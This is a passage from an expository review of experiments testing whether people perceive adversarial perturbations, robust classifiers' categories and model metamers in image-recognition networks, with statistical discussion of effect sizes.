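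The third experiment is the most convincing. In the first, people might have chosen the sharper cat. In the second, the two perturbations were equally large, but a separate test showed that people found one of the images more distorted. In the third, Veerabadran and colleagues used the same pairs for both questions, and people's answers depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks. A general preference for the cleaner image can't explain that. Because the question is odd when the image shows an omelette, people may have interpreted it in different ways, but this should have weakened the effect, not created it.

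In the third experiment, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time even at 2 levels. A network not used to make the perturbations matched them 85.3% of the time on the same kind of choice. When people classified single perturbed images directly, they made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 levels.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from CNNs with perturbations from vision transformers. Tested separately, each kind shifted people's choices slightly (51.5% and 52.5%), with no reliable difference between them. When people saw one image of each kind, both aimed at the same class with a budget of 16 levels, they chose the transformer's image 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformers' perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges.

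This might mean that people respond more to changes in contours, which would fit their reliance on shape. But both images in a pair were aimed at the same class, so a participant who preferred the more structured image for some other reason would have made the same choice. The two sets didn't differ in brightness or contrast, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Also asking about an unrelated class, as in the omelette experiment, would have been a better check.

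None of these tasks measures whether people can detect a perturbation, which takes a simpler test. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey that shows people 50 photographs, with perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and asks whether each one has been perturbed. The instructions use 8 levels as the example of a highly perturbed image and 1 level as the example of a change that is hard to see. That fits poorly with the common claim that perturbations of 8 levels are imperceptible. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of models that predict brain responses, took more care and used a pilot experiment to confirm that people couldn't detect the noise at the budget it relied on.

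### Why 52% is not recognition

Suppose 400 people each make 24 choices between two images, and 52% of the 9,600 answers match the perturbation. That is 4,992 matches, 192 more than guessing would give on average. Chance typically moves the total by about 49 in either direction. The excess is almost four times that, so the perturbation very probably influenced the choices.

For a single participant, the effect amounts to 12.5 matches instead of 12, a difference nobody could notice in their own answers. All 400 people could sincerely report that they had guessed every time, and perhaps none of them could say what the pattern shows.

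An average of 52% could also come from occasional clear recognition. If people clearly saw the cat in one trial out of 25 and guessed in the others, they would be right in 4% of trials by recognition and in another 48% by luck. In their third experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual images produced the effect. This is evidence for a weak influence spread over many images rather than occasional clear recognition.

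People need very little information to choose between two options. If a perturbation towards "plane" made a photograph slightly bluer, as Nakkiran suggested, "plane" would be a better guess than "dog", even if nothing in the picture was shaped like a plane. Adding "boat" and "whale" to the options would make the blue tint much less helpful, as the table lamp and the missile did for the volcano.

In the experiments on perturbed photographs described here, participants always chose between answers or images that the researchers had supplied. The weak effects could therefore mean either that the perturbations contain only slight evidence that helps people guess, or that they contain patterns people could name but that are too faint to see over a photograph. To test recognition, researchers could show people a magnified perturbation without its photograph and ask them to describe it in their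 own words.

### Perturbations from standard and robust models

Perturbations made with networks trained to resist attacks have a far stronger effect on people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared four ResNet-50s, one standard and three adversarially trained with whole-image budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers attacked each network with budgets of up to 30 and showed people the resulting images. If a perturbation spreads evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, a budget of 30 allows a change of about 20 levels per colour value. Veerabadran and colleagues' largest perturbations are similar in size, at 16 levels, which is at most about 24 on the whole-image scale.

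The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab, with no time limit. At a budget of 30, perturbations from the model trained with a budget of 3 changed people's answers in about 90% of cases. Perturbations from the standard model had almost no effect. Random noise of the same size also leaves people's answers unchanged.

Gaziv and colleagues then perturbed images towards particular classes, for example a dog towards "crab". When the perturbations came from the robust models trained at budgets of 3 and 10, people chose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The standard model's perturbations again had no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class within the same budget didn't work either, so the robust models' perturbations were much more efficient than blending.

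The effect was about as strong when people saw the image for 800 milliseconds as when they saw it for only 100. It also appeared with photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the intended class 55% of the time. When the images were made from pure noise, people chose the intended class 70% of the time, although some of the resulting pictures weren't convincing.

This comes much closer to recognition than choosing one of two images 52% of the time. People picked the intended animal from a list of nine, even though the original photograph showed a different one. But they still had a list to choose from, and a picture that only vaguely resembles a crab may look more like a crab than like any of the other eight animals.

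But the patterns that people responded to were mostly robust features in the usual sense. The most effective model was trained to resist changes of up to 3, and the attack made changes of up to 30. A feature that survives a change of 3 but not one of 30 is robust at the budget used in training. The experiment therefore supports Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust models use recognisable features, and its evidence comes from people who hadn't made the pictures.

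The standard model's perturbations are more relevant to non-robust features, since small changes can reverse much of what such a model uses. These perturbations were as large as the robust model's, but people ignored them, so a perturbation's size can't explain its effect on people.

This seems to contradict Veerabadran and colleagues, whose perturbations came from standard networks and did influence people. The task partly explains the difference. When people name the animal in a single photograph, the original animal dominates, so a slight lean towards another class is unlikely to change the answer. Comparing two versions of the same photograph removes the original animal's advantage.

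The perturbations also differed. Gaziv and colleagues attacked one network at a time, while Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six together and required the attack to still work after rotation and resizing. Both requirements favour patterns that many networks share, as Menn and colleagues' averaging does. Elsayed and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. The more networks they attacked, the more dog-like the perturbed picture appeared. They didn't test this example on participants.

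In the experiments with standard networks, perturbations that fooled several networks had a small influence on people when the task was sensitive enough to detect it. The experiments don't show that people can recognise the class an attack is aimed at.

### Robust classifiers that disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robust networks see much as people do, as Gaziv and colleagues' results might suggest. It uses images that two robust classifiers classify differently. The classifiers were two CNNs and two transformers, all trained adversarially on ImageNet with a budget of 4 levels. An image generator called BigGAN produced the images, and a search procedure adjusted its input until two classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as lion and race car.

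Sixty people each judged 168 of the 1,008 images. They chose between the two classes the classifiers had given, said how confident they were, and had no time limit. The images were not altered versions of photographs, so there was no perturbation budget. The task tested which of two objects people thought a picture showed.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made with it. These scores had to average about 50% whatever people chose, because the two classifiers used for each image always gave different answers and people had to pick one of those answers. The scores do show that none of the four classifiers was much closer to people than the others.

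People's agreement with each other is more informative. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. So most of the images were not ambiguous to people, and one of the two classifiers gave an answer that most people rejected. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images near the boundary between a network's classes also divide people. In this experiment, however, two networks could give different answers for an image on which people mostly agreed.

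Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images, so their scores weren't fixed in advance. On average, these classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images are unusually hard for robust classifiers, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. But adversarial training clearly doesn't give a network the same categories as a person, even if its perturbations often look meaningful.

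### Images that only the network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for image changes that matter to people but not to a network, the opposite of adversarial perturbations. They used the matching procedure behind the robustified training sets, but started from random noise and matched the network's responses at a chosen stage to those produced by a photograph. The resulting image, called a *metamer*, is physically different from the photograph but nearly equivalent to it for the network.

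Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise, then clicked one of 16 icons, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. Each experiment had about 20 participants. For ten standard networks, people recognised most metamers that matched an early stage. For metamers that matched the last stages, people's accuracy fell almost to chance, although the networks still classified them correctly.

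Adversarial training made the metamers from late stages much easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than photographs. Training with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations didn't have this effect, and neither did training on stylised pictures, which raises a network's shape bias. A network can therefore show more shape bias on the cue-conflict test while its metamers remain just as unrecognisable to people.

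Greater robustness didn't reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 vision models, robustness and recognisability were correlated (0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One had a first layer modelled on the brain's visual cortex, and the other blurred its internal maps before shrinking them. People found the blurring network's metamers substantially easier to recognise.

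These experiments directly test whether people can pick an image's category from a list of 16, but they don't isolate non-robust features. A metamer contains whatever produces the right responses in the network, plus anything in the starting noise that doesn't affect those responses. If much of the noise doesn't affect them, the picture will look like noise even if people could recognise the useful part by itself. Feather and colleagues found that metamers became easier to recognise when the search favoured smooth images, but were still harder to recognise than those from adversarially trained networks.

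Other networks usually couldn't recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 either. In general, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did. Much of what made a metamer unrecognisable was therefore specific to one network. The non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures were different, because new networks could learn them and then use them on ordinary photographs. When people can't recognise a metamer, that is good evidence that the network ignores differences people notice, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't recognise the features that networks share.
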